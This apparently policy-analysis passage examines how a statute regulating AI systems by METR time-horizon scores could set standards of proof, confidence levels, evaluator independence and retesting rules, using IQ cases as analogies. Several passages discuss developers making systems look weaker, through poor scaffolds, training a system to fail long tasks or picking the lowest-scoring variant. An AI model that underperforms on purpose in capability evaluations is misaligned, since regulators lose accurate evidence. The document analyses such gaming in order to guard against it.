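*The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a Florida rule that treated anyone with an IQ score above 70 as not intellectually disabled and excluded other evidence. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down this rule because an IQ score is imprecise and represents a range. A defendant who scores 75 or below must have the chance to present evidence about everyday functioning.

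A time-horizon law that compared only the best estimate with the threshold would make a similar mistake. If the estimate is the median of the probability distribution, such a law in effect applies the preponderance standard, whatever standard its text names. *Hall* interprets the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, so it does not apply to AI companies, but its reasoning about measurement is still relevant.

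In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the defendant had an IQ score of 74, with a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court discounted the lower end because it thought he had been depressed and had probably made little effort on the test. The Supreme Court held that such sources of error could not narrow the range. A regulator might likewise want to ignore the lower end of an interval because it suspected a developer had used a poor scaffold. A defendant facing execution and a developer facing restriction both have a reason to score badly. A statute could let the agency reject a poorly run test and order a new one, instead of letting it keep the result and ignore the lower end of the interval.

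Joseph Smith, an Alabama prisoner, had five IQ scores: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The trial court called it a "close case", considered evidence about his everyday functioning, and found by a preponderance of the evidence that he was disabled. The Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should consider several scores together, but dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith*, in May 2026 without answering, which left Smith's victory in place. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, pointed out that the parties had not offered a single method. Alabama had suggested the median, the average, a composite score, the overlap of the ranges, or the highest score, and none of the experts at the hearing had used any of them. In dissent, Justice Alito complained that the Court had left lower courts without workable rules.

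The choice of method could have decided the issue of Smith's intellectual functioning. His five scores averaged 74.6. If the tests had independent errors with a standard error of 2.5 points each, the average would have a standard error of about 1.1 and a 95% interval from 72.4 to 76.8, which is above 70. But the Court warned in *Hall* that repeated tests can share the same flaw, in which case similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Professional groups also told the Court that when several scores cluster far below the population average of 100, the person's true score may be even lower than those scores.

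Time-horizon estimates have the same problem, because tests on one task suite share that suite's errors. Averaging six such tests makes the result look more precise than it is. A statute that allows several estimates should specify how to combine them, and should treat tests as separate evidence only if they use different tasks.

### A reporting duty and a ban

The cut-off depends on the ratio between *c* and *h*, so multiplying both by the same number leaves it unchanged. Kaplow points out that high stakes make both kinds of mistake worse, so a ban's larger consequences do not by themselves justify requiring stronger proof for a ban than for a reporting duty. A legislature has to ask how much loss a particular measure causes when it is unnecessary and how much harm it prevents when it is needed.

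Suppose that wrongly banning a system and wrongly allowing it would each do 100 units of harm, so the cut-off for the ban is 50%. A reporting duty might prevent only a tenth as much harm as the ban, which makes *h* 10 units, but wrongly imposing it might do only a thousandth as much harm as a wrongful ban, which makes *c* 0.1 units. The cut-off for reporting is then 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. At that cut-off, the reporting duty would cover Opus 4.6 even if the time-horizon threshold were 90 hours.

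On these illustrative numbers, a reporting duty should probably have a very low cut-off. Of the five candidates, the 5% cut-off fits best, with the burden of proof on the developer. A false restriction would then mean some unnecessary paperwork. The 75% and 95% cut-offs fit badly because the regulator would have to prove that a system is above the threshold before it could demand the information that might prove it. If the best cut-off is 1% or lower, a full test is probably not worth running, and the law could require reports from every developer whose system meets the compute or screening trigger.

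The harm from wrongly banning a system is what society loses, which may be much less than the developer's lost revenue. Customers lose little if they can switch to a similar system that remains legal. They lose a lot if the banned system can do something useful that no other system can, and better tests a year later may not make up for that loss.

The cost of a false clearance is harder to estimate because a system above the line may cause no harm at all. Suppose a false ban costs $100 million. If each system wrongly allowed has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe that the ban would have prevented, *h* is $1 billion and the cut-off is about 9%. If the chance is one in 10,000, *h* is $100 million and the cut-off is 50%. Much of the disagreement about the standard of proof for a ban is therefore probably about how likely a catastrophe is.

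The 5% cut-off for a ban makes sense only if a false clearance is 19 times as bad as a false restriction. If the line were eight hours and measurement errors were like those for Opus 4.6, this cut-off would ban a system measured at two hours, even though it would have only about a one-in-18 chance of being above the line. Such a ban is hard to justify for a model that runs on its developer's servers and that an agency can withdraw. It is easier to justify for a system whose weights the developer plans to publish, at least when the line marks a capability that could cause a catastrophe.

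The 95% cut-off has the opposite weakness. It treats a false ban as 19 times as bad as a false clearance, and a legislature that believed this would have little reason to enact the ban. Such a strict standard makes sense mainly as protection against abuse of power.

The three middle cut-offs are all plausible for a ban. Preponderance suits a hosted model if the two mistakes are about equally harmful, and it produces the fewest mistakes overall if the probabilities are accurate. But the outcome for a system near the line then depends on small choices, such as whether to count METR's public tasks. A 25% cut-off suits the release of weights, because a false clearance is permanent. A 75% cut-off suits a ban on a useful system that the agency can monitor and withdraw later.

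The formula simplifies by treating every system above the line as equally dangerous. If harm rises with the horizon, the top of the interval matters as well as the probability of crossing the line. Opus 4.6 has a 21% chance of being above a 24-hour line, including about a 5% chance of a horizon over 50 hours. A more precisely measured system could have the same 21% chance of being above 24 hours but almost no chance of being above 50. The expected harm from Opus 4.6 would then be greater, which would justify a somewhat lower cut-off for systems with wide intervals.

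A statute can set a different probability cut-off for each consequence and apply them all to the same test. If it required reporting at a 5% probability that a system's time horizon exceeds 24 hours, and a ban at 50%, Opus 4.6's developer would have to report, but the model could stay on the market. The reports could include the model's results on new and longer tasks, which would narrow the interval around its estimated time horizon before the agency had to decide on a ban.

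## Turning the legal standard into a confidence level

A cut-off such as 25% refers to the probability that a particular system is above the time-horizon threshold. Evaluators report confidence levels, which describe how often a method goes wrong over many uses. To convert one into the other, a decision-maker needs to assume how likely the system was to be above the threshold before anyone tested it.

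### Why 95% confidence is not a stricter "more likely than not"

A shopkeeper tosses a coin from the till five times and gets five heads. A fair coin does this about 3% of the time, so the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. But if only one coin in 10,000 has two heads, the chance that this coin does is only about 0.3%. If the coin came from the pocket of a magician who carries as many two-headed coins as fair ones, the chance would be 97%.

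Three heads in a row fail a 95% significance test, because a fair coin produces them one time in eight. But if the coin was equally likely to be fair or two-headed before the tosses, three heads make it 89% likely to be two-headed. So a hypothesis can be more likely than not even when the evidence for it fails the test. Evidence can also pass the test when the hypothesis is still less likely than not.

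Courts have long had trouble with this difference. Kaye (1983), in *Statistical Significance and the Burden of Persuasion*, wrote that judges and agencies are sometimes unsure whether they must follow scientists' standards for testing hypotheses. The side that offers statistics wants an expert to call them significant, but Kaye, a law professor, saw reason to question whether courts should admit such testimony. Neil Cohen, also a law professor, later proposed using confidence intervals to define the burden of persuasion. Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, replied that confidence intervals and the burden of persuasion are different kinds of thing.

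A time-horizon case involves at least three percentages. With an eight-hour threshold, 50% is the system's success rate on tasks of a given length, 95% is the reliability of the evaluator's method, and the tribunal's belief that the system is above the threshold might be 83%. Barnes (2001) calls this last kind the "belief probability" and separates it from the other probabilities that come up in cases with statistical evidence. An expert who testifies to being "95% sure" could mean either that the method is 95% reliable or that the system is 95% likely to be above the threshold.

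Schachtman Law's *Scientific illiteracy among the judiciary* (2012) criticises a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, for confusing the significance level with the burden of proof in litigation over the diet supplement ephedra. Rakoff thought that requiring significance at the 5% level would change the plaintiffs' burden of proof and demand more certainty from epidemiologists than from other experts. His reasoning was wrong because the 5% level does not measure certainty. But he had a point about the effect, since a court that ignores every result short of significance does make it harder for the side with the burden to win.

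In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a drug company's argument that reports of side effects matter to investors only if there are enough of them to be statistically significant. Investors had accused the company of hiding reports that users of its cold remedy had lost their sense of smell. However, Kobayashi, Gelbach and Burtis note in *Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance* (2017) that fixed significance levels from academic practice persist in other areas of law.

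*Matrixx* concerned whether a securities suit could go ahead, but it suggests that courts will be reluctant to read a 95% test into a statute that doesn't mention one. It would not stop a legislature from writing such a test into a time-horizon law.

### How the mix of applicants changes the result

Suppose a test clears 5% of the systems that are truly above the threshold and 60% of those below it. The share of clearances that are mistakes depends on what proportion of the applicants are above the threshold. The table assumes 1,000 applicants.

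| Applicants truly above the line | Above and cleared | Below and cleared | Share of clearances that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 540 | 1% |
| 50% | 25 | 300 | 8% |
| 70% | 35 | 180 | 16% |

The meaning of a failed test depends even more on the share of applicants above the line. If 10% are above it, 95 systems above the line and 360 below it fail, so a system that fails still has a 79% chance of being below. A legislature that wanted a preponderance standard but wrote "95% confidence" would restrict all 455. If 70% of applicants are above the line, 85% of the systems that fail are above it, and restricting them is consistent with preponderance.

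The calculation can also run backwards, from a legal standard to a confidence level. Let *b* be the share of applicants above the line, *π* the share of systems below the line that the test clears, and *q* the largest acceptable share of false clearances among all clearances. The test may then clear at most this fraction of the systems above the line:

$$\alpha = \pi \times \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

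The confidence level the developer needs is 1 − *α*. If the legislature wants no more than 5% of clearances to be false, and *π* stays at 60%, the answers are:

| Applicants truly above the line | Largest *α* | Confidence level needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 72% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 97% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 98.6% |

In practice the levels would be even further apart, because a looser test clears more of the systems below the threshold than a stricter one does. A confidence level that suits this year's applicants may also be too low for next year's, since a larger share of systems will tend to exceed any fixed threshold as they improve.

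These figures are averages over all cleared systems. A system that barely passes is more likely to be above the threshold than one that passes easily, so a tribunal judging a single system should use its measured horizon, not just whether it passed.

### Who should choose the starting assumption

The 83% probability that Claude Opus 4.6 is above an eight-hour line comes from reading METR's interval as a probability distribution, which assumes that every doubling of the horizon was equally likely before the test. Under that assumption, the system started with even odds of being above or below the line. If the agency had instead started with odds of five to one that the system was below, the same results would have put the probability that it is above at about 49%.

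If the statute doesn't set a starting point, each side can hire an expert who uses one that favors it. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, 5% of all systems were above the line, compared with about 60% of those the screening test flagged. If a flagged system then failed the test in the tables above, an expert who started from all systems would put its chance of being above the line at 11%, while one who started from flagged systems would put it at 78%. Under the preponderance standard, the developer would win on the first figure and lose on the second.

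A tribunal might try to stay neutral by starting from a probability of 50%. Under preponderance, the slightest evidence would then decide the case, so a measured horizon of eight hours and five minutes could be enough to restrict a system. The tribunal might instead avoid choosing a starting probability by treating the confidence level as the standard of proof, but the real standard would then change with the mix of applicants.

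The agency is probably best placed to choose the starting assumption, through a public rule that applies to every system in a defined class, such as all those that meet the screening trigger. It will have the measured horizons of earlier applicants' systems and can update the assumption each year. A legislature would be too slow to do this. If each tribunal chose for itself, two developers with the same test results could get different outcomes.

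A developer might object that the agency is judging its system by other companies' products. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, raise a similar objection on behalf of people whom AI systems assess for jobs or services. They argue that an institution must justify its choice of comparison group, and that dignity requires treating a person as an individual. The dignity argument doesn't apply to software, but it still makes sense to require a relevant comparison group. The rule could let a developer show that its system belongs in a different class, for instance because it is much smaller than the others.

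### Wording that changes the result

A statute that requires "95% confidence" should specify a one-sided bound, because METR's two-sided interval would require each party to prove its case with 97.5% confidence. With errors like those for Opus 4.6 and an eight-hour threshold, a two-sided test widens the undetermined band from 1.9–16 hours to about 1.5–18 hours. With a threshold of five and a half hours, the regulator could prove its case against Opus 4.6 under a one-sided test but not under a two-sided one.

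The required success rate makes a bigger difference. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. Changing the required rate can also reverse the order of two systems. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was the longest METR had published, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Going by the best estimates, a 30-minute threshold at 80% success would have put the OpenAI model above the threshold and Opus 4.5 below it.

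The 80% figure also has technical problems. METR (2026) explained in January that its two-parameter curve can't fit success rates on short and long tasks separately. A system that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon and drop below a legal threshold. METR described the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and thought a more flexible curve would be better.

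"80% success" can also mean two things. Moss (2026) distinguishes, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, between the chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length and the average chance on a random task of that length. The second is lower because unusually hard tasks pull the average down more than easy ones raise it. For one recent model, Moss's 80% horizon was about 110 minutes on the first definition and 5 minutes on the second, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR used the second definition in a different model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. The two definitions agree at 50% success, which is a good reason to define the threshold in terms of the 50% horizon.

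Nuclear safety analysis reduces this kind of confusion by stating two percentages. Under the "95/95" criterion, an engineer must show with 95% confidence that the reactor fuel has at least a 95% probability of staying within a safety limit. The probability accounts for varying reactor conditions, while the confidence describes the strength of the evidence. An engineer can meet the criterion by running 59 random simulations, provided the fuel stays within the limit in all of them. If the true probability were below 95%, that would happen less than 5% of the time, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is about 4.8%.

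A time-horizon rule could state its two percentages in the same way, by requiring the developer to show with 95% confidence that the system fails at least 50% of eight-hour tasks. If a drafter copied the nuclear figures and required at least 95% failure, a developer could prove its case with 59 failures in 59 independent tasks. But with METR's formula and a *β* of 1, only a system with a 50% horizon of about 25 minutes or less would qualify, rather than one of eight hours or less.

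Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similar division of work for AI systems in general. A public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and specifies the conditions in which the system will operate. A statistical tool then calculates an upper bound on the actual failure rate. They take the idea from aviation, where a safety-critical function may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They concede that the result depends on how well the sampled inputs match real use. Neither their certificate nor the 95/95 criterion includes an initial assumption about how likely a system is to comply, so neither gives a tribunal the probability that a particular system complies.

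When a statute has more than one requirement, it is also unclear whether the standard of proof applies to each requirement or to all of them together. If the statute restricts only systems that are both above eight hours and "general-purpose", the regulator might prove each point to 70%. Each is more likely than not, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, a 2013 essay in the Yale Law Journal, avoids this paradox by treating preponderance as a ratio between the probabilities of competing accounts. The regulator would then win, because its account has a 49% chance of being true and the most likely alternative has a 21% chance. The drafter can remove the ambiguity by stating that the standard applies to each requirement separately.

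### What METR's interval leaves out

METR's interval covers the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, but not mistakes in the analysis. Until March 3, 2026, METR's software included a penalty that made every fitted curve shallower than the data supported. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR. A system with a published horizon of 9.5 hours could have fallen to 7.6 hours, below an eight-hour threshold, without any new test.

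The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. METR refitted the Opus 4.6 results with 11 alternatives, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. A version that gave every AI system the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on its real performance, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit failures on easy tasks. A developer could therefore lower its system's measured horizon by making the system more reliable on easy tasks.

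Human task times are another source of error. METR found that 80% of individual timed attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. The longest listed times are the most likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the task times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It considered the result very uncertain and could not rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

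| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Best estimate against an eight-hour line |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | Above |
| Every task under 15 minutes passed | about 9 h | Above |
| Same slope for every AI system | about 8 h 20 min | Above |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | Below |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | Below |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | Below |

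Most of these figures are inside METR's interval, and the lowest is at its edge. The choice of analysis therefore matters little under a 95% standard, where Opus 4.6 is undetermined anyway, but it can determine the classification under preponderance.

A November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler points in the other direction. It treated the human times as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons, which widened the intervals by 14%. If the widening applies on a log scale, the undetermined band for an eight-hour threshold would run from about 1.6 to 17.5 hours. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raised horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because those who give up would often have needed longer than those who finish. The same increase would bring the noise-corrected figure for Opus 4.6 back up to about 10 to 11 hours.

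The same reanalysis tested a systematic error, one that affects all the human times in the same direction. An error as large as the typical difference between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. More runs or tasks would not reduce this error if the new human times had the same bias. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

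In their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian changed the statistical model instead of the human times. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve. One of their two models also used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same set of answers. They fitted the models on some task families, predicted the results on others, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both models scored better than METR's approach on all 12.

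For six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the different statistical models gave almost the same curves. The choice of model therefore matters less to a legislature considering an eight-hour threshold than to one considering a ten-minute threshold. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than those now in the suite may not follow the same pattern, and they recommend checking horizons against diagnostic plots that would reveal a change.

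They also found that repeated runs carry less information than they seem to. If an AI system's runs on a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. A statutory test that counts passes should therefore count tasks, not runs, because six attempts at one task are far weaker evidence than one attempt at each of six tasks.

A statute that prescribes the curve, the method for timing people and the treatment of failed attempts would end many of these disputes. The legislature would have to set its threshold using the same method, because a system that measures eight hours under one method may measure ten under another.

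### Whether the interval should bind the tribunal

A tribunal that may look only at the published interval could misclassify a system. If the line were 20 hours, the developer of Opus 4.5 would narrowly fail to prove that the system was below it, because the upper end of the interval was 20 hours 25 minutes. But METR's own staff thought a horizon that long was implausible, based on other evidence, so a tribunal that could weigh the whole record would probably clear the system.

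The regulator can also use other evidence, such as an AI system's completion of a project that would take people months, when the system's test result is inconclusive. In formal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act requires US agencies to consider the whole record, or the parts that a party cites. *Matrixx* also supports this approach, because the Court refused to let one statistical threshold exclude other evidence that a reasonable person would consider.

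The case for a binding test is that expert judgment about AI is unreliable too. On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Less than two months later, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Each side can also select outside evidence that favors its position. One informal estimate, based on other benchmarks, put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 190 to 210 minutes, rather than METR's 289. A developer facing a four-hour (240-minute) threshold would submit that estimate, and the regulator would look for different benchmarks.

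A fixed test also treats similar companies alike and leaves less room for political pressure. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of reasoning in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), a case about disability benefits. Experts had testified case by case on whether a claimant could find suitable work, and the results were inconsistent. The government replaced much of that testimony with a table based on age, education, work experience and physical capacity. The Court upheld the table, even though the statute entitled each claimant to an individual hearing. Claimants could still argue that the table did not fit their circumstances.

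Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking, when results are inconclusive, whether an action would be justified at every value the evidence supports. For Opus 4.6, that range runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an eight-hour threshold, a ban would not be justified at the low end, and unconditional clearance would not be justified at the high end. A duty to report further test results could be reasonable at both. This approach works well if the law offers an intermediate measure, but it gives no answer if the only choices are a ban and full clearance.

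A statute could combine the two approaches by making the test result binding when its one-sided bound is clearly on one side of the threshold, unless a party proves that the test was defective. For systems in the undetermined band, the tribunal would weigh the whole record, using the agency's starting assumption and the statute's cut-off probability. The agency could limit selective use of evidence by listing in advance which other benchmarks and long projects count. The drawback is that many important cases would still depend on judgment.

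## Running the classification from filing to appeal

A statute that leaves close cases to judgment also has to control how the evidence reaches the decision-maker. A developer may want to hide a bad result or repeat a test until it gets a good one, and an agency may be tempted to do the same. The table follows a case through six steps and gives a typical failure at each.

| Step | Who acts | What can go wrong | How it shows |
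|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the protocol and the line | The agency, by public rule | The agency changes the method while a case is open | The same runs now give a different horizon |
| File | The developer | The filed version differs from the one on sale | The fingerprints of the two sets of weights don't match |
| Test | An independent evaluator | A poor scaffold makes the system look weak | A system of known ability also scores low in that setup |
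| Decide | The agency | The agency relies on evidence it has never seen | The decision cites an evaluator's opinion but no data |
| Review | A court | The case outlasts the product | The developer replaces the system before judgment |
| Reclassify | The agency | An old classification stays on an improved system | New runs beat the results on file |

### Fixing the protocol, filing and testing

Some of the definition belongs in the statute and some in the agency's rules. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI paper, explains that a statutory definition is harder to challenge in court, while an agency can update its own definition faster. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined the two approaches. It would have set a compute threshold until 2027 and required a state agency to choose the next one, with the old threshold staying in force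 until the agency acted. A time-horizon statute could likewise set the threshold at eight hours and 50% success, and leave the task suite and the curve to the agency.

The agency should publish its protocol before anyone files and decide each case under the version in force on the filing date. Otherwise an official who knows a system's results could choose the method that gives the answer they want.

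The developer then files the system's test history, its scaffold and a digital fingerprint of its weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The fingerprint matters because developers sometimes test one version and sell another. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found no guarantee that the version of a model listed on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, matched the one the developer offered to the public.

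The test typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but crashes and broken tasks often force restarts. Reviewers then check that the model had a large enough computing budget and re-score some runs. Any restart or re-scored run can change the result, so an evaluator working for an agency should log each one and, where possible, use reviewers who don't know how close the result is to the threshold.

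The agency will also need more capacity than METR has had, because an agency with a statutory duty to classify can't skip a system. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon, and it warns that it may skip releases because its capacity is limited.

Cen and Alur argue that an auditor needs at least black-box access, meaning the auditor can choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs. Evidence from such tests clearly comes from the system, and the developer doesn't have to reveal its code. But black-box tests can't establish what the developer intended. An evaluator who suspects that a developer trained its system to fail long tasks would also need the training records.

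Evaluators must also be independent of the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. The EU's Digital Services Act limits how many consecutive years an auditor may serve the same platform. A time-horizon law could go further by having the agency assign the evaluator and pay it from a fee charged to every developer.

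### When a developer withholds evidence

An evaluator with good access may still be unable to show anyone else the evidence. METR's work at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and Brinsa reports that it covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

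According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions were and whether a finding depended on them. But readers can't check why METR chose a factor of two when its plausible range was so wide.

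An evaluator's terms can be weaker still. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which covers another part of the report, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A statute should still rule out such a veto, because an evaluator that hopes for future access has a reason to avoid provoking one.

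A British parliamentary committee is now trying to get the missing evidence. In November, its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a reason to keep material from the public does not justify withholding it from the committee.

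Byrne's second request is close to what lawyers call sealed review. The decision-maker and outside experts who have promised secrecy see all the evidence, and the public gets a version without the trade secrets. This protects a developer from its competitors, but the public still has to trust the people who saw all of it.

A developer that carries the burden of proof has its own reason to accept sealed review. If the regulator carries the burden, it needs the power to order disclosure and penalize refusal.

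One such penalty is an adverse inference, in which the decision-maker assumes that withheld evidence would have hurt the party withholding it. A federal appeals court discussed its use in agency hearings in *UAW v. NLRB* (1972), a labour case. How much weight the inference deserves depends on how often developers with systems below the threshold also refuse. Suppose the open evidence makes it 45% likely that a system is above the threshold. If 90% of developers with systems above the threshold and 30% of those with systems below it would withhold their records, a refusal raises the probability to 71%. If both groups withhold equally often to protect trade secrets, the probability stays at 45%.

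Sealed review strengthens the inference because it removes the innocent reason for refusing. If only 5% of developers with systems below the line still refused, compared with 50% of those with systems above it, a refusal would raise the probability that a system is above the line to 89%.

If the regulator bears the burden under a preponderance standard, an inference that raises the probability of a model being above the threshold from 45% to 71% turns a clearance into a restriction. If the developer must show with 95% probability that the model is below the threshold, the inference changes nothing, because the developer already fails when that probability is 45%. The burden also determines the effect of poor evidence. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That finding would have been enough to reject a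 filing under the precautionary rule, but it would not have helped a regulator with the burden of proof, since a weak argument that a model is below a threshold is not evidence that the model is above it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment, and that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature until they make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify. "This system's 50% horizon is below eight hours" is such a claim. An agency could publish each task's length and whether the system passed without revealing the task or the developer's training methods, so it should need far fewer redactions than METR's assessment did.

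### Repeated attempts

A test at 95% confidence clears a system exactly at the line 5% of the time. If the developer may retest until the system passes, the chance of at least one clearance in *k* independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If attempts were independent, the chance of clearance would be about 23% for five attempts and 40% for ten. But attempts on the same task suite aren't independent, because they share the suite's errors. If the errors of any two attempts had a correlation of 0.8, five attempts would give about a 12% chance of clearance, still more than double the intended rate.

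Developers already choose among many attempts when a high score helps them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Under the precautionary rule, a developer would instead look for the variant with the lowest score.

An agency can't fully correct for attempts it doesn't know about. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants can require the same correction as anywhere from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar their errors are. An outsider knows neither the number of variants nor their similarity, but can calculate how many hidden attempts it would take for a result to exceed the error limit. For example, a result that would occur by chance 1% of the time in a single attempt still meets a 5% limit after five independent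 attempts but not after six.

The remedy is to make developers register each official test before it starts and to count every registered result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends similar rules for Chatbot Arena, with permanent publication of all scores and a limit of perhaps three variants tested at once. The agency should have to register its tests too, because a regulator that keeps testing until one result is above the threshold inflates the rate of false restrictions in the same way.

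A developer can still test variants in private on its own tasks. This does little harm if the official tasks are secret and new, because a variant that scored low by chance in private is no more likely than the others to do so again. A variant that scores low for a real reason may have a deliberately weak scaffold, which registration doesn't address.

The simplest way to allow for several registered tests is to divide the 5% among them. Three tests at 1.67% each keep the total at or below 5%, no matter how similar their errors are. But each test is then harder to pass. With errors like those for Claude Opus 4.6 and an eight-hour threshold, the developer would need a measured horizon below about 1.3 hours instead of 1.9.

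*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that lets the auditor check the results after every task and stop at any time. With an ordinary test, an auditor who keeps checking is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no real effect. The method treats the test as a series of bets against the default.

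For an eight-hour line, suppose the default is that a system passes at least half of all eight-hour tasks. The evaluator bets that its true success rate is only 20%. A score starts at 1. After each failure, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and after each pass by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4:

$$\text{score} = 1.6^{\,\text{failures}} \times 0.4^{\,\text{passes}}$$

The developer has proved its case when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. Seven straight failures are enough, as are nine failures and one pass. A system exactly at the line is equally likely to fail a task, which multiplies the score by 1.6, or pass it, which multiplies the score by 0.4. These multipliers average 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how long testing goes on. For a system with a true success rate of 20%, the developer would need about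 17 tasks on average to prove its case.

The evaluator can use the same results to keep a second score for the regulator. This score rises with each pass and falls with each failure. Testing stops when either score reaches 20. Zhou and colleagues show that running two such tests together needs no extra correction, because at most one of the defaults can be true. If the tasks run out before either score reaches 20, the system is undetermined.

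A time-horizon test would have to differ from theirs in one respect: the evaluator must draw tasks at random from the prescribed population. Their auditor looks for hidden weaknesses by choosing the cases where the system seems most likely to fail. They point out that such a selection can't measure average performance, and a time horizon is a kind of average.

Developers would still have to register their tests, because a developer that could abandon a low-scoring test and start again at 1 would get a new 5% chance each time. The method also doesn't correct for poor testing. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, auditors with weak strategies often passed a system that had a real flaw.

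### What to do with an undetermined system

Claude Opus 4.6 cannot be classified as above or below an eight-hour threshold under a 95% standard of proof. The law could restrict such a system fully, clear it fully, or put it in a provisional class with lighter duties and an expiry date.

METR published its time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 on February 20, 2026. Under full restriction, the developer would have had to keep the model off the market until it could prove that the horizon was below eight hours. METR added much longer tasks to its suite only in November, nine months later, and at the recent pace the longest horizons would have grown more than fivefold by then. Under full clearance, the model would have stayed on sale and nobody would have had to test it again. If the developer had published the weights, later proof that the model was above the threshold would have come too late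 to withdraw them.

In a provisional class, the developer could offer the model from its own servers but not publish the weights. It would have to report serious incidents and run the agency's new tasks. The table compares the expected losses under the three treatments, assuming that a false restriction and a false clearance would each cause a loss of 100 units over the period. It also assumes that provisional duties would cause a loss of 10 units if the system is below the threshold, and leave 20 units of harm if it is above. The two probabilities come from METR's full suite and from its private tasks alone.

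| Treatment of Opus 4.6 | Expected cost if it is 83% likely to be above | Expected cost if it is 45% likely to be above |
|---|---|---|
| Full restriction | 17 | 55 |
| Full clearance | 83 | 45 |
| Provisional class | 18 | 15 |

On these numbers, the provisional class has the lowest expected loss for any system whose probability of exceeding the threshold is between about 11% and 82%. Its expected loss also depends less on which estimate is right than those of the other treatments do. The range would shrink if provisional duties prevented little harm or were nearly as burdensome as a ban.

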